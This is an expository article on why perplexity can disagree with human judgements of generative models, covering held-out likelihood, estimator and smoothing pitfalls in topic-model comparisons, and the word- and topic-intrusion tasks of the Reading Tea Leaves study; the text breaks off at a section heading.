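# Why perplexity can disagree with human judgements of generative models, and how the Reading Tea Leaves study changed evaluation

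## How perplexity became the standard score, up to 2008

Generative models of text assign a probability to every possible word or document. Perplexity measures how well such a model predicts text it was not trained on, and a lower score is better. Speech recognition engineers introduced it in the 1970s. Researchers later applied it to topic models, which sort large collections of documents by theme, and it is still a standard measure for large language models.

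People also judge these models more directly, by reading the text a model writes or deciding whether the topics it finds make sense. Their judgements do not always agree with perplexity. The 2009 study *Reading Tea Leaves* found that topic models with better perplexity did not have more understandable topics, and sometimes had less understandable ones. The result mattered because the case for perplexity was, and still is, strong.

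### Held-out text and the formula

To compute perplexity, a researcher sets some text aside before training. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, trained their models on 90% of a document collection and kept back the other 10%. The text kept back is the held-out data. The probability that the trained model gives to it is the held-out likelihood, which researchers usually report as a logarithm per word or per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Perplexity turns that average logarithm back into an ordinary number:

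perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log q(wᵢ) )

Here N is the number of held-out words, and q(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th word. In most language models, that probability depends on the preceding words.

Suppose the held-out text has four words, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −2.30 and −3.00, which average −1.84, so the perplexity is exp(1.84), or about 6.3. Multiplying the four probabilities, taking the fourth root and inverting it gives the same number. Blei and Lafferty (2007), in *A correlated topic model of Science*, describe perplexity as the effective number of equally likely words, so this model did about as well as one that chose evenly among about six words at each step.

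Because perplexity averages logarithms, a single badly predicted word can dominate the average. If the last probability falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, the perplexity of the four words rises from 6.3 to 20. If it falls to zero, the perplexity is infinite, however good the other three predictions were.

### Why a low score means a good model, in one sense

The theoretical argument for perplexity rests on an identity from information theory. Let P be the true distribution that text comes from, and Q the model's distribution. The cross-entropy H(P, Q) is the model's expected log loss, that is, the average of −log Q(x) over text x drawn from P. Perplexity on held-out data is the exponential of an estimate of this quantity. Adding and subtracting log P(x) splits it in two:

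H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match.

For example, if a source produces "yes" three quarters of the time and "no" one quarter, and a model gives each a probability of one half, the cross-entropy is exactly 1 bit per word (a bit is the unit that base-2 logarithms give). The entropy of the source is about 0.81 bits, and the remaining 0.19 bits come from the model's error. The entropy is the same for every model of this source, so it cancels when two models are compared on the same text, and the model with the lower expected log loss is closer to the source in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

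Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM (1992) trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 583 million words. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, they reported its cross-entropy on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American prose, as 1.75 bits per character, or a perplexity of about 3.4 per character. Cross-entropy is entropy plus a Kullback-Leibler term that cannot be negative, so 1.75 bits is also an upper bound on the entropy of English as that corpus represents it. A file compressor that used the model would need 1.75 bits per character, against 4.43 for the standard Unix compression program of the day.

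The bound holds only if the model's builders have not seen the test text. Brown and colleagues point out that one could otherwise write a model that gives the test sample a probability of one and everything else zero. Even limiting the model to characters that happen to occur in the test sample would have lowered their figure.

Perplexity needs no human raters, because each word of the held-out text serves as the correct answer to what comes next. It takes little computation and works for any model that yields probabilities, whatever its internals. It also matches the way most such models learn, since maximum likelihood training raises the probability of the training text and perplexity measures whether that gain carries over to new text.

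Perplexity has limits that its users knew about. Nobody knows the entropy of English exactly, so perplexity can show which of two models is closer to the truth but not how close either one is. The figure also depends on the vocabulary and on how the researcher cleaned the text, which is one reason Brown and colleagues predicted characters, which don't require an agreed word list. Perplexity also can't score a method that predicts well without producing probabilities. Hal Daumé, a researcher in natural language processing, complained about this in a 2014 blog post, *Perplexity versus error rate for language modeling*. As an example of a way round it, he cited a 2007 paper by Roark, Saraclar and Collins, who reported a speech recogniser's errors instead of perplexity.

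In 1992, Brown and colleagues wrote that models with lower cross-entropy "lead directly to better performance" in speech recognition, machine translation, handwriting recognition and spelling correction. This is an empirical claim, which the identity above does not guarantee. They also acknowledged that, linguistically, the trigram idea "seems almost moronic". Their model predicted well by counting, without representing meaning or discourse, so it was already an open question what good prediction was evidence for.

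### What speech recognition found

Speech recognition was the natural place to test the claim. Brown and colleagues trace perplexity to a 1977 conference paper by Bahl and colleagues, who proposed it as a measure of how hard a recognition task is. The field also had a measure of success that didn't depend on perplexity. This was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. A recogniser combines an acoustic model, which scores how well the sounds fit each candidate word, with a language model, which scores how likely that word is in context. An experimenter can therefore change only the language model and see how the word error rate changes.

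The claim held up well for simple models. The Language Log post *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports an experiment by Lee and Chen. A model that looked back one word had a perplexity of 110 and led to a word error rate of 7.4%, while one that looked back two words had a perplexity of 58 and led to an error rate of 5.1%.

In the late 1990s researchers began to report cases where perplexity was a less reliable guide to word errors. Iyer and colleagues warned of this, as did Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld in *Evaluation Metrics For Language Models*. In a paper from that period on broadcast news, Weng, Stolcke and Sankar combined models trained on several kinds of text, which cut perplexity by 20% but the word error rate by only 1.8%. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999) reported in *A new metric for stochastic language model evaluation* that perplexity tracks word errors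 well among simple models that look back a fixed number of words, but poorly among more complicated ones.

In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson (1999) described mixture models, which blend many small models of different topics or styles, that had much lower perplexity than an ordinary trigram model but did not reduce errors. To find out why, they trained a mixture on only 42% of the data, which raised its perplexity to 134.4, the same as the trigram model's. The word error rate was 37.9% with the trigram model and 39.3% with the mixture. They also plotted how often each model gave the spoken words a high, middling or low probability, and the two curves were almost identical.

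The difference between the models therefore had to lie in the probabilities they gave to words that nobody had said. Perplexity uses only the probability of the word that occurs and ignores how the model divides the rest. Suppose a speaker says "their", and two models each give it a probability of 0.1. One spreads the remaining 0.9 thinly over thousands of words, while the other puts 0.4 on "there", which sounds the same. The two models have the same perplexity, but a recogniser using the second is much more likely to write the wrong word.

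Clarkson and Robinson also built 50 language models, and perplexity still correlated strongly with word error rate across them, at 0.955. Their own measure, which adds information about how the model spreads its probability, had a correlation of 0.971, compared with 0.966 for the logarithm of perplexity alone. When they used this measure to choose the weights of a mixture, the word error rate fell from 38.2% to 38.1% in one test and from 42.3% to 41.9% in another. The gain over all their tests was statistically significant but small.

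The high correlation and the matched pair are compatible. The 50 models ranged from crude ones with little training data to much better ones, and almost any sensible score will correlate with errors across a range that wide. Perplexity could still mislead a researcher choosing between two good models of different kinds.

Perplexity tracks word error rate even less closely across different tasks. A lecture slide titled *Performance vs. Perplexity* lists broadcast news with a perplexity of 200 to 250 and a word error rate of 20%, and conversational speech with a perplexity of 100 to 150 and a word error rate of 30%. People in conversation use more predictable words but pronounce them less clearly. The slide gives a rule of thumb from William Fisher of NIST, the US standards agency, that estimates the word error rate as −12.37 + 6.48 · log₂(perplexity). At a perplexity of 225, the rule yields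 about 38%, nearly double the slide's figure for broadcast news. These comparisons provide little evidence about how to choose a language model for a single task, but they show how much the final result can depend on things perplexity does not measure, in this case the sound of the words.

### Topic models take over the score

Topic models were introduced around the time of these warnings, and they had no outside measure as well established as word error rate. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. The topics are not specified in advance. The fitting procedure searches for topics and mixtures that make the training documents probable, and people then interpret each topic from a list of its most probable words.

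The best known of these models is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which Blei and colleagues introduced. It assumes that every document came about as follows:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution whose draws are lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. The draw might be 70% arts and 30% education.
2. For each word position, draw one topic according to those proportions.
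3. Draw a word from that topic's distribution.

The model ignores word order, an assumption known as "bag of words". It calculates a word's probability in a document by multiplying the word's probability under each topic by that topic's proportion of the document, then adding the results. If "school" has a probability of 0.001 under arts and 0.02 under education, its probability in a document that is 70% arts and 30% education is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.0067. The proportions are unknown for a new document, so the held-out likelihood also averages over all the values they could take.

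LDA addressed a problem in an earlier model, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), which Hofmann presented in *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (1999). pLSI also mixes topics within a document, but it stores a separate list of topic proportions for each training document instead of drawing them from a distribution. The newswire collection that Blei and colleagues used had roughly 14,700 training documents and a vocabulary of 23,075 words. For a collection of that size, a pLSI model with 100 topics needs about 2.3 million numbers for the topics and another 1.5 million for the proportions, and the second figure grows with every document added. Because the proportions belong to particular training documents, pLSI also has no natural way to assign a probability to a new document.

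Blei and colleagues used perplexity to show the consequence. When they scored new newswire articles by averaging over the topic proportions stored for training documents, pLSI's perplexity was 7,052 with two topics and about 17 million with 100. Perplexity is sensitive to single words, as described above, and a new article contains some word to which the stored mixtures give almost no probability. Hofmann's workaround, which refits the proportions on the test document itself, prevents these extreme values. LDA still had lower perplexity than this version of pLSI, even though the refitting gives pLSI the advantage of using the test data.

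The correlated topic model (CTM) changes the first step. Under a Dirichlet distribution the topic proportions are nearly independent, so knowing how much of a document is about genetics barely helps predict how much is about disease. Blei and Lafferty instead draw a list of numbers from a multivariate normal distribution, then exponentiate each number and divide by the total to get proportions. The normal distribution has a covariance for every pair of topics, so topics can vary together. On 1,452 articles that the journal *Science* published in 1960, the CTM gave held-out text a higher probability than LDA at every number of topics they tried. LDA's held-out likelihood peaked near 30 topics and the CTM's near 90. When only a few words of an article were visible, the CTM's perplexity on the remaining words was nearly 200 lower than LDA's, or roughly 10%.

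Each of these papers used held-out prediction as its main evidence that the new model was better. Hofmann called likelihood, "or, equivalently, the perplexity", the crucial quantity for judging a model. He also used held-out performance to decide when to stop training, so it affected the models themselves as well as how they were ranked.

Results on practical tasks mostly agreed with perplexity. Hofmann tested pLSI on document retrieval using average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked near the top. On a collection of medical abstracts, simple word matching scored 44.3, latent semantic indexing, the older non-probabilistic method, scored 51.7, and pLSI scored 63.9. Blei and colleagues replaced all the word counts in a news classification task with 50 LDA topics, which cut the number of features by 99.6%, and accuracy rose in almost all cases. These gains come from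 comparing whole methods, so they cannot show that lowering perplexity further within one family of models would bring a further gain.

### Topics, text and tasks

People can judge at least three different things about a generative model, and perplexity stands in a different relation to each.

Up to 2008, there was fairly good evidence that models with lower perplexity were usually more useful for tasks such as transcribing speech or finding documents. There were exceptions, but someone could detect them by running the task.

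Perplexity scores the probability a model gives to text written by people, so it also doesn't measure the quality of the text the model itself writes. (Generative perplexity, a later measure, uses a second model to score that output.) LDA is an extreme case. It predicts the words of newspaper articles better than its rivals did, but its three steps produce words in no order, which nobody would accept as a newspaper article. This is not a failure on the part of Blei and colleagues, who said they were not attempting language modelling, but it shows that a model's perplexity can improve while its writing stays unreadable.

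The third is the set of topics inside the model. These were often the main attraction of topic models, because they were supposed to help people explore an archive. But the held-out likelihood depends on the topics only through a sum, and different topics can produce the same sum. For example, a vocabulary might contain only the words "goal", "match", "vote" and "party". One model has a sports topic split evenly between "goal" and "match", and a politics topic split evenly between "vote" and "party". Another has topics that a reader couldn't name, one split evenly between "goal" and "vote" and the other between "match" and "party". For a document that draws equally on both topics, each model gives every word a probability of 0.25, so both have a perplexity of 4.

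The two models would score differently on a document purely about football. The model with a sports topic can give "goal" and "match" a probability of one half each, for a perplexity of 2, while the other cannot get below 4. Scoring models on prediction therefore rewards topics whose words occur together, so it is reasonable to expect better perplexity to bring better topics. The formula alone does not determine how strong this reward is in a real collection, with a hundred topics and thousands of mixed documents.

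The published examples were encouraging but imperfect. Blei and colleagues printed the top 15 words of a topic they named "Education". The list begins with "school", "students", "schools" and "education", but further down it includes "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti", two Haitian presidents and their country. Perplexity has no separate penalty for such a mixture. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues declined to make any "epistemological claims" for topics beyond their use in representing probability distributions. For their map of topics in *Science*, Blei and Lafferty removed by hand the topics that were very rare or that had captured front matter rather than a subject. This human judgement of which topics made sense did not enter their comparison with LDA, which used only held-out prediction.

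## The difficulty of comparing models trained by different algorithms, 2009

LDA and the correlated topic model owed much of their reputation to held-out likelihoods. Researchers can only estimate these likelihoods, and the result depends on the method they choose. In 2009, the year *Reading Tea Leaves* compared such figures with human judgement, several research groups examined how reliable the figures were. They found that a difference in estimation or tuning could easily be mistaken for a difference between models.

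### A sum over every assignment of topics

If someone knew a new document's topic proportions, its likelihood would be a simple product over its words. The difficulty lies in averaging over the unknown proportions, which is equivalent to adding up every way of giving one topic to each word:

P(w) = Σ_z P(w | z) · P(z)

Here w stands for the document's words and z for one complete assignment of topics to them. P(z) is the prior probability of that assignment, before anyone looks at the words. A 100-word document under a 200-topic model has 200¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 10²³⁰. The sum does not split into a small sum for each word because all the words in a document share the same topic proportions, so putting one word in a sports topic makes that topic more probable for the others.

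Blei and colleagues avoided the sum by using a lower bound on the log likelihood. They replaced the posterior, the distribution over topics given the document's words, with a simpler distribution that ignores most of the dependence between words, and adjusted it to maximize the bound. The bound is lower than the true log likelihood by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the simpler distribution and the posterior. A perplexity computed from the bound is therefore too high, by an unknown amount that can differ between models.

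### Estimators that miss in opposite directions

*Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* (Wallach, Murray and colleagues, 2009) compared the estimators then in use with two alternatives. The simplest estimator, importance sampling from the prior, draws many possible topic proportions and averages the document's probability under each. This average approaches the correct value as the number of draws grows, but it relies on rare draws that suit the document.

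The earlier four-word model, with its sports topic ("goal" and "match") and politics topic ("vote" and "party"), shows the problem. If a document consists of 20 sports words and the share of sports is s, its probability is (s/2)²⁰, which is proportional to s²⁰. If every value of s from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average of s²⁰ is 1/21, or about 0.048, but a draw of s = 0.5 gives about 0.000001. 86% of single draws fall below this average, and the long-run average is right only because a few draws near s = 1 make up for the rest. With 200 topics, suitable draws are far rarer, and a sample of practical size will probably contain none.

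The harmonic mean method errs in the other direction, giving estimates that are too high. It draws samples from the posterior, so they already fit the document, and uses the fact that 1/P(w) equals the posterior average of 1/P(w | z). Wallach and colleagues applied it to topic assignments, but the same identity holds for topic proportions, which show the flaw more clearly. In the example, the correct average of 1/s²⁰ is 21. Half of that comes from draws with s below 0.5, which the posterior produces about once in two million draws, so any realistic sample misses them. A typical single draw gives an estimate of 0.52, about eleven times the true value of 0.048. Newton and Raftery expressed reservations about the method when they introduced it in 1994, but several topic modelling papers, including one by Wallach, used it anyway because it needed little computation and was easy to program.

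Annealed importance sampling moves gradually from the prior to the posterior. It starts with a topic assignment drawn from the prior, where the document's words carry no weight, and raises that weight from 0 to 1 in thousands of small steps. After each step it uses Gibbs sampling to redraw each word's topic given the current topics of the other words. Each step contributes a factor, which is the document's probability under the current assignment raised to the power of the step size. The product of these factors estimates the likelihood.

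The Chib-style estimator rearranges Bayes' rule. For any single assignment z*,

P(w) = P(w, z*) / P(z* | w)

The numerator is easy to compute because it involves only one assignment, z*. To estimate the denominator, the method runs Gibbs sampling and averages the probability that the next pass would produce exactly z*. Wallach and colleagues chose a z* that fitted the document well. They started the sampling from it and ran both forwards and backwards, which removes a tendency to overestimate.

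The left-to-right algorithm, which Wallach had proposed in 2008, uses the fact that a document's probability is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. It maintains several independent sets of guesses, called particles, about the topics of the words so far. At each new word, it does the following:

1. In each particle, redraw the topic of every earlier word, given that word and the topics of the other earlier words.
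2. Count how many earlier words each topic has and add the prior's contribution. This gives the particle's topic proportions for the new position, and hence a probability for the new word, summed over all topics.
3. Draw a topic for the new word and add it to the particle.
4. Average the new word's probability over the particles and add the logarithm of the average to a running total.

After the last word, the running total is the estimated log likelihood. For example, suppose the document is "goal", "match", "vote", and the prior counts as one imaginary word in each topic. "Goal" has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. Sports now has two of three counts, so "match" has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. Politics then has one of four counts, so "vote" has a probability of 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8. The product is 1/96, which gives a perplexity of 4.6. One particle gives the exact answer here because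 each word can belong to only one topic. In a real model, most words have some probability under many topics, so the particles differ and their average is an approximation.

Computing time grows with the square of the document's length because of the redrawing in step 1. A 200-word document with 20 particles needs about 400,000 redraws, which took Wallach and colleagues 3.2 seconds. In *A recursive estimate for the predictive likelihood in a topic model*, Scott and Baldridge (2013) proposed an approximation that amounts to using a single particle. Its computing time grows only in proportion to length.

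Wallach and colleagues tested the estimators on two sets of synthetic documents, generated by a 3-topic and a 50-topic model, and three sets of real text, consisting of online discussion posts from 20 Newsgroups, biomedical abstracts and *New York Times* articles. For the real text, they trained models with 200 topics. For each data set, they fixed the topics and scored the same fifty held-out documents with every estimator, averaging over ten runs, so any disagreement had to come from the estimation.

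The harmonic mean greatly overestimated the likelihood on all five data sets, even with 50,000 samples per document, because one or a few samples dominated each estimate. Simple importance sampling usually gave large underestimates. Versions that used the document's words to propose better assignments did better, but the best of them was still significantly worse than the Chib-style estimator. The Chib-style and left-to-right methods both did well, and left-to-right was consistently better on the real text. Part of that lead may be due to bugs in the Chib-style code. After Matthew Willson reported them, Wallach and colleagues released a corrected version and wrote that they had probably under-reported the method's performance.

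Annealed importance sampling with 10,000 steps was meant to be the reference, but on 20 Newsgroups it gave a lower likelihood than the left-to-right method because it did badly on some long documents. The two agreed when annealing used 20,000 steps. Importance sampling, annealing and the Chib-style method all tend to fail by underestimating, so when they disagree, the highest estimate is probably the most accurate. This rule doesn't work for the harmonic mean, which can greatly overestimate the likelihood.

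These errors would matter less if they shifted every model's score equally. Wallach and colleagues checked this on the 50-topic synthetic data, where they knew the true topics, by mixing in random topics in increasing amounts. Compared with left-to-right, importance sampling from the prior understated how much worse the damaged topics were. They concluded that poor estimators can change the result of a model comparison, and that the margin may be wrong even when the ranking is correct. Their experiments show the error in the margin more directly.

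Small differences are hard to detect even with good estimators. In 2014 Foulds and Smyth, in *Annealing Paths for the Evaluation of Topic Models*, trained 50-topic models on two collections of research papers and made a slightly worse copy of each model by reassigning 5% of the words to random topics. With little computation, annealed importance sampling scored the original higher for 49% of test documents in one collection and 51% in the other, which is about chance. Left-to-right scored the original higher for 64% and 80%, and for 85% and 91% with much more computation. Foulds and Smyth got better results with little computation by annealing directly from one model to the other, which estimates the ratio of the two likelihoods in one run. They still generally preferred left-to-right for comparisons over a whole collection.

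Researchers are still developing new methods for this problem. Glasserman and Lee (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, draw topic proportions from a distribution concentrated near those that best fit the document, then reweight the draws to correct for this. With a 10-topic model, their method had lower error than sampling from the prior on all 7,532 newsgroup posts they tested. Sampling from the prior is a weak baseline, though, and they did not compare their method with left-to-right.

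### Scoring the second half of a document

Document completion requires less computation. A researcher estimates each held-out document's topic proportions from its first half and then scores only the second half. With the proportions fixed, the score is a simple product over the remaining words. Blei and Lafferty used this kind of test on partly visible *Science* articles.

The test is fair only if the words used to set the topic proportions are not also scored. In the earlier example, the document was "goal", "match", "vote". A model with four topics, each containing a single word, is useless because it has no information about which words occur together. With the same kind of prior, its likelihood is 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6, which gives a perplexity of 4.9, worse than the 4.6 of the model with sports and politics topics. But if a researcher fits the proportions to all three words and then scores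 those same words, the ranking reverses. The model with sports and politics topics does best with a sports share of two thirds, which gives a perplexity of 3.8. The single-word model puts a third on each of the three words that occur, which gives a perplexity of 3.0. Hofmann's refitting for pLSI has this flaw, and every extra topic adds another number that can be fitted to the test document.

Splitting the document removes the flaw, but Foulds and Smyth point out that document completion measures how well a model can "orient" itself from part of a text, whereas the full likelihood measures how probable the whole document is. They suspected that document completion could distort comparisons between priors in either direction. A better prior may help the model recover the topic proportions from the first half, but seeing that half also makes the prior matter less. The usual way of calculating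 the score also introduces errors, because it fixes the proportions after the first half instead of updating them with each further word. Wallach and colleagues found that this method performed much worse than annealed importance sampling on the same task, despite using far more computation, and that it too understated the damage from random topics.

### Smoothing that looked like a better algorithm

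Even with a good estimator, a comparison is unfair if one of the models had worse settings during training. Asuncion, Welling and colleagues (2009) studied this problem for LDA in *On Smoothing and Inference for Topic Models*. Researchers could train LDA by Gibbs sampling, variational inference (which uses the kind of bound described above) or maximum a posteriori estimation, which looks for the single most probable set of topics and proportions. Published comparisons had reported substantial differences in perplexity between such algorithms.

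Asuncion and colleagues wrote out the calculation each algorithm repeats when it assigns a word to a topic. Apart from a division by the topic's total count, the weight on topic k for word w in document j is approximately

(N_wk + η − c) · (N_kj + α − c)

N_wk is the number of times the word currently belongs to the topic, and N_kj is the number of words in the document that belong to that topic. The hyperparameters η and α smooth the model by adding a little to every count, so that rare words and topics keep some probability. The algorithms differ mainly in c, which is 0 for Gibbs sampling, about 0.5 for variational inference and 1 for maximum a posteriori estimation.

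For a word with a count of 2 and η = 0.1, Gibbs sampling therefore uses 2.1 and variational inference uses about 1.6. This difference of about 0.5 hardly matters for a count of 200, but it matters a good deal for the many rare words in a large vocabulary. Earlier studies had set both hyperparameters to small values such as 0.1 for every algorithm, which in effect gave variational inference less smoothing than the other algorithms.

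The experiments covered seven text collections of 979 to 19,500 documents. On papers from the machine learning conference NIPS, with 40 topics, Asuncion and colleagues set the two hyperparameters in three ways. With both at 0.1, variational inference had substantially worse perplexity than Gibbs sampling and two newer "collapsed" variational algorithms. The gap narrowed when each algorithm learned its own values during training, and narrowed further when they tried six values for each hyperparameter, 36 combinations in all, and picked the best on separate validation documents. For maximum a posteriori estimation, they added 1 to each value they tried to cancel the algorithm's offset.

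Part of the remaining gap arose because variational inference subtracts the half while learning but normally not while predicting. Correcting this as well largely removed the difference between variational inference and the standard collapsed algorithm. In a demanding case, the smallest collection with 100 topics, the two were 16 perplexity points apart, while separate runs of one algorithm commonly varied by about 10. The algorithms also did equally well at a practical task, when Asuncion and colleagues used 10-topic models to sort newsgroup posts by group. Every algorithm reached a mean average precision of 0.14 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

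Automatic tuning could also give misleading results. CVB0, one of the collapsed algorithms, had higher perplexity with 160 topics than with 80 because the training procedure had set η too high. With the value of η from the 80-topic model, perplexity fell to 1,464 and matched Gibbs sampling. A reader who saw only the first result might have concluded that 160 topics were too many.

This is good evidence that much of the reported advantage of one LDA algorithm over another came from smoothing. It is weaker evidence about LDA's lead over pLSI, because the experiments did not include pLSI's own training method. Asuncion and colleagues did ask whether new models had real merit or had just been compared with badly tuned ones. I think the burden of proof is on anyone who reports a lead without tuning the baseline.

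### Priors that allow some topics to be common

Asuncion and colleagues varied the amount of smoothing but applied it equally to all topics. In *Rethinking LDA*, also published in 2009, Wallach, Mimno and McCallum asked whether smoothing should be equal. Under the usual symmetric prior, every topic has the same expected share of a document before anyone sees the words. An asymmetric prior allows some topics to be common across documents and others rare, with the differences learned from the data. The prior over words within topics can also be symmetric or asymmetric, and they tested all four combinations on patent abstracts, newsgroup posts and newspaper articles.

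An asymmetric prior over the topics in a document helped, but an asymmetric prior over the words in a topic brought no real benefit. On the patent abstracts with 50 topics, the held-out log probability per token was −6.18 with both priors symmetric and −6.13 with an asymmetric prior over topics. Changing only this prior thus lowered perplexity by 5%, from about 483 to 459. Two papers could both report results for "LDA" and differ by that much because they used different priors.

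The asymmetric prior also changed the topics. Wallach, Mimno and McCallum had deliberately left common words such as "the" and "of" in the patents. With symmetric priors, these words spread through the topics, and one topic's list began "a field emission an electron the". The asymmetric prior gathered most of them into a few very common topics, leaving others such as "carbon nanotubes nanotube catalyst". It improved both prediction and readability, although the evidence for readability is a printed sample of word lists, not a test with readers.

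The choice of estimator can hide this improvement. When Foulds and Smyth repeated the comparison on NIPS papers with a small computing budget, left-to-right gave the asymmetric model 1.6% lower perplexity. Their own ratio method gave it about 1% higher perplexity when they annealed in one direction and slightly lower perplexity in the other. They took the disagreement between directions as a sign that the method had not converged. A researcher who had run only the first direction would have concluded that the asymmetric prior was worse.

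### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The models need the same training and test documents and the same vocabulary, and a shared data set name does not guarantee either. The versions of 20 Newsgroups in the three 2009 studies had vocabularies of 14,492, 22,695 and 27,059 words, and the smallest came from a subset of only 540 posts. A model that gave every word equal probability would have a perplexity of 14,492 on one version and 27,059 on another. (Tokenizers cause a similar problem for large language models.)

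The estimator also has to be the same, with enough computation and repeated runs to show that the difference is larger than the noise. In document completion, the estimator includes the method that infers the topic proportions. Asuncion and colleagues let each algorithm infer the proportions of the test documents in its own way, which is reasonable for comparing complete systems, but their scores therefore reflect both the quality of the topics and the quality of the inference. Someone who wants to compare the topics alone, as one would before asking people to read them, should score both sets with the same inference method.

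Each model's hyperparameters should be tuned with comparable effort, on documents outside the test set and over a range that suits its algorithm. Using identical settings can make the comparison unfair. For maximum a posteriori estimation, η = 1.1 provides roughly the smoothing that η = 0.1 provides for Gibbs sampling, so models listed with the same η in a table may have been smoothed by different amounts.

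## The word intrusion and topic intrusion tasks

Even a fair comparison of held-out likelihoods cannot show whether people understand a model's topics. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) set out to measure this directly. David Blei, one of the five authors, had helped invent both LDA and the CTM.

Chang and colleagues objected to a mismatch between how researchers presented topic models and how they measured them. Most papers printed lists of topics as a sign that the model had found meaningful themes, or simply asserted that it had. Rexa, a search engine for scholarly papers, even displayed each paper's topics to its users. But the usual scores, held-out likelihood and success at outside tasks, did not require anyone to read the topics. Chang and colleagues noted that researchers used these scores even for models designed to have coherent topics. Their example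 was a 2007 paper by Boyd-Graber, Blei and Zhu, so the criticism also applied to their own work.

A direct test was hard to design because no collection of documents comes with a list of its correct topics. Chang and colleagues therefore planted a wrong item among the model's output and checked whether people could find it. In the slides for their talk, they listed their goals for the experiment as "Quick", "Fun" and "Consistent". They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small jobs for pay, and eight people answered each question.

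### Word intrusion

The first task tests whether the top words of a topic belong together. Each question is made as follows:

1. Pick a topic from the model at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Draw a sixth word, the intruder, from words that have a low probability in this topic but a high probability in some other topic.
3. Shuffle the six words, show them to a person, and ask which one does not belong.

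In the paper's example, the six words are "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". Most people pick "apple" at once because the others are all animals. The paper contrasts this with "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", where nothing connects the words and people have to guess.

The intruder must have a low probability in the topic so that it is unlikely to share the topic's theme. If the intruder in a list of animals were "goat", even someone who understood the topic perfectly couldn't find it. The intruder must also have a high probability in another topic, because people might pick out a rare word just for being rare. If they rejected "ocelot" from a list of kitchen equipment, its rarity might be the reason, since they might also reject an obscure kitchen tool.

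The score is called model precision, and it is the share of people who find the intruder:

model precision = (number of people who choose the intruder) / (number of people asked)

If seven of eight people pick "apple", the animal topic has a model precision of 0.875. A person who guesses has a 1 in 6 chance of being right, so a meaningless topic should score about 0.17 on average.

A low model precision score can have more than one cause. One topic from a model of *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis", which was one of the model's own words, so at most one person found the planted word. A list with no theme could easily get the same score, since eight people guessing at random will give no more than one correct answer about 60% of the time. The individual answers would cluster on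 one word in the first case and scatter in the second, but model precision records only the fraction that were correct.

Chang and colleagues told people to attend to the meanings of words and ignore grammar and spelling. They also removed proper nouns from the texts before training, because early trials had required "too much encyclopedic knowledge". The intruder varied from person to person, so the eight people saw slightly different versions of each topic, as Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) point out in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*. To make the task more engaging, people could see the "correct" answer after giving their own, presented as if it came from another user. Small trials suggested that this did not bias people's answers.

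### Topic intrusion

A model can have readable topics and still attach them to the wrong documents. In the topic intrusion task, a person sees the title and opening of a document, along with four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three of the topics have the highest weights, or topic proportions, in that document. The fourth, the intruder, is drawn at random from the low-weight topics. The person tries to pick the intruder.

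In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) give an example from a model of US senators' Facebook posts. One list begins "jobs, business, energy", another "work, project, forward" and a third "oil, energy, security". The intruder is "day, family, holiday, summer, beach, play, sunshine, vacation". They note that the lists provide a clue in addition to the document. Someone could probably find this intruder without reading the post, so a correct answer is only partial evidence that the model described the post well.

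To save time, people saw only the opening of each document, which was the first 500 characters according to the slides. Chang and colleagues argued that newspaper and encyclopedia articles usually start with an overview, and that people browsing an archive see similar snippets. But the model uses the whole document, so if an article about a football club discusses the club's debts only near the end, a correctly assigned finance topic may look like an intruder.

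The score for this task, the topic log odds, takes into account how serious each mistake is:

topic log odds = (1/S) · Σₛ [log θ(intruder) − log θ(topic chosen by person s)]

S is the number of people, and θ is the weight of a topic in the document. A person who finds the intruder contributes zero, because the two terms are equal. Anyone else has chosen one of the three topics with higher weights, so their contribution is negative. The best possible score is therefore 0.

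Suppose the intruder has a weight of 0.01. Six of eight people find it, and the other two choose a topic with a weight of 0.2. Each mistake contributes log(0.01/0.2), or about −3.0, so the topic log odds are (6 × 0 + 2 × −3.0)/8, or about −0.75.

The penalty grows with the weight of the chosen topic. In the slides' example, where the intruder has a weight of 0.05, choosing a topic with a weight of 0.15 contributes −1.1, and choosing one with a weight of 0.5 contributes −2.3. The larger penalty is reasonable because rejecting a topic that the model assigns to half the document is a bigger disagreement with the model.

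But the penalty also depends on the intruder's weight, which people never see. If that weight were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the same eight answers would give −1.32 instead of −0.75. Models differ in how close to zero their weights for unused topics are, partly because of smoothing, so two models can get different scores from identical answers. For the same reason, topic log odds have no fixed chance level. It helps to also report the share of people who found the intruder, which would be 1 in 4 with random guessing.

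### Why not ask for ratings?

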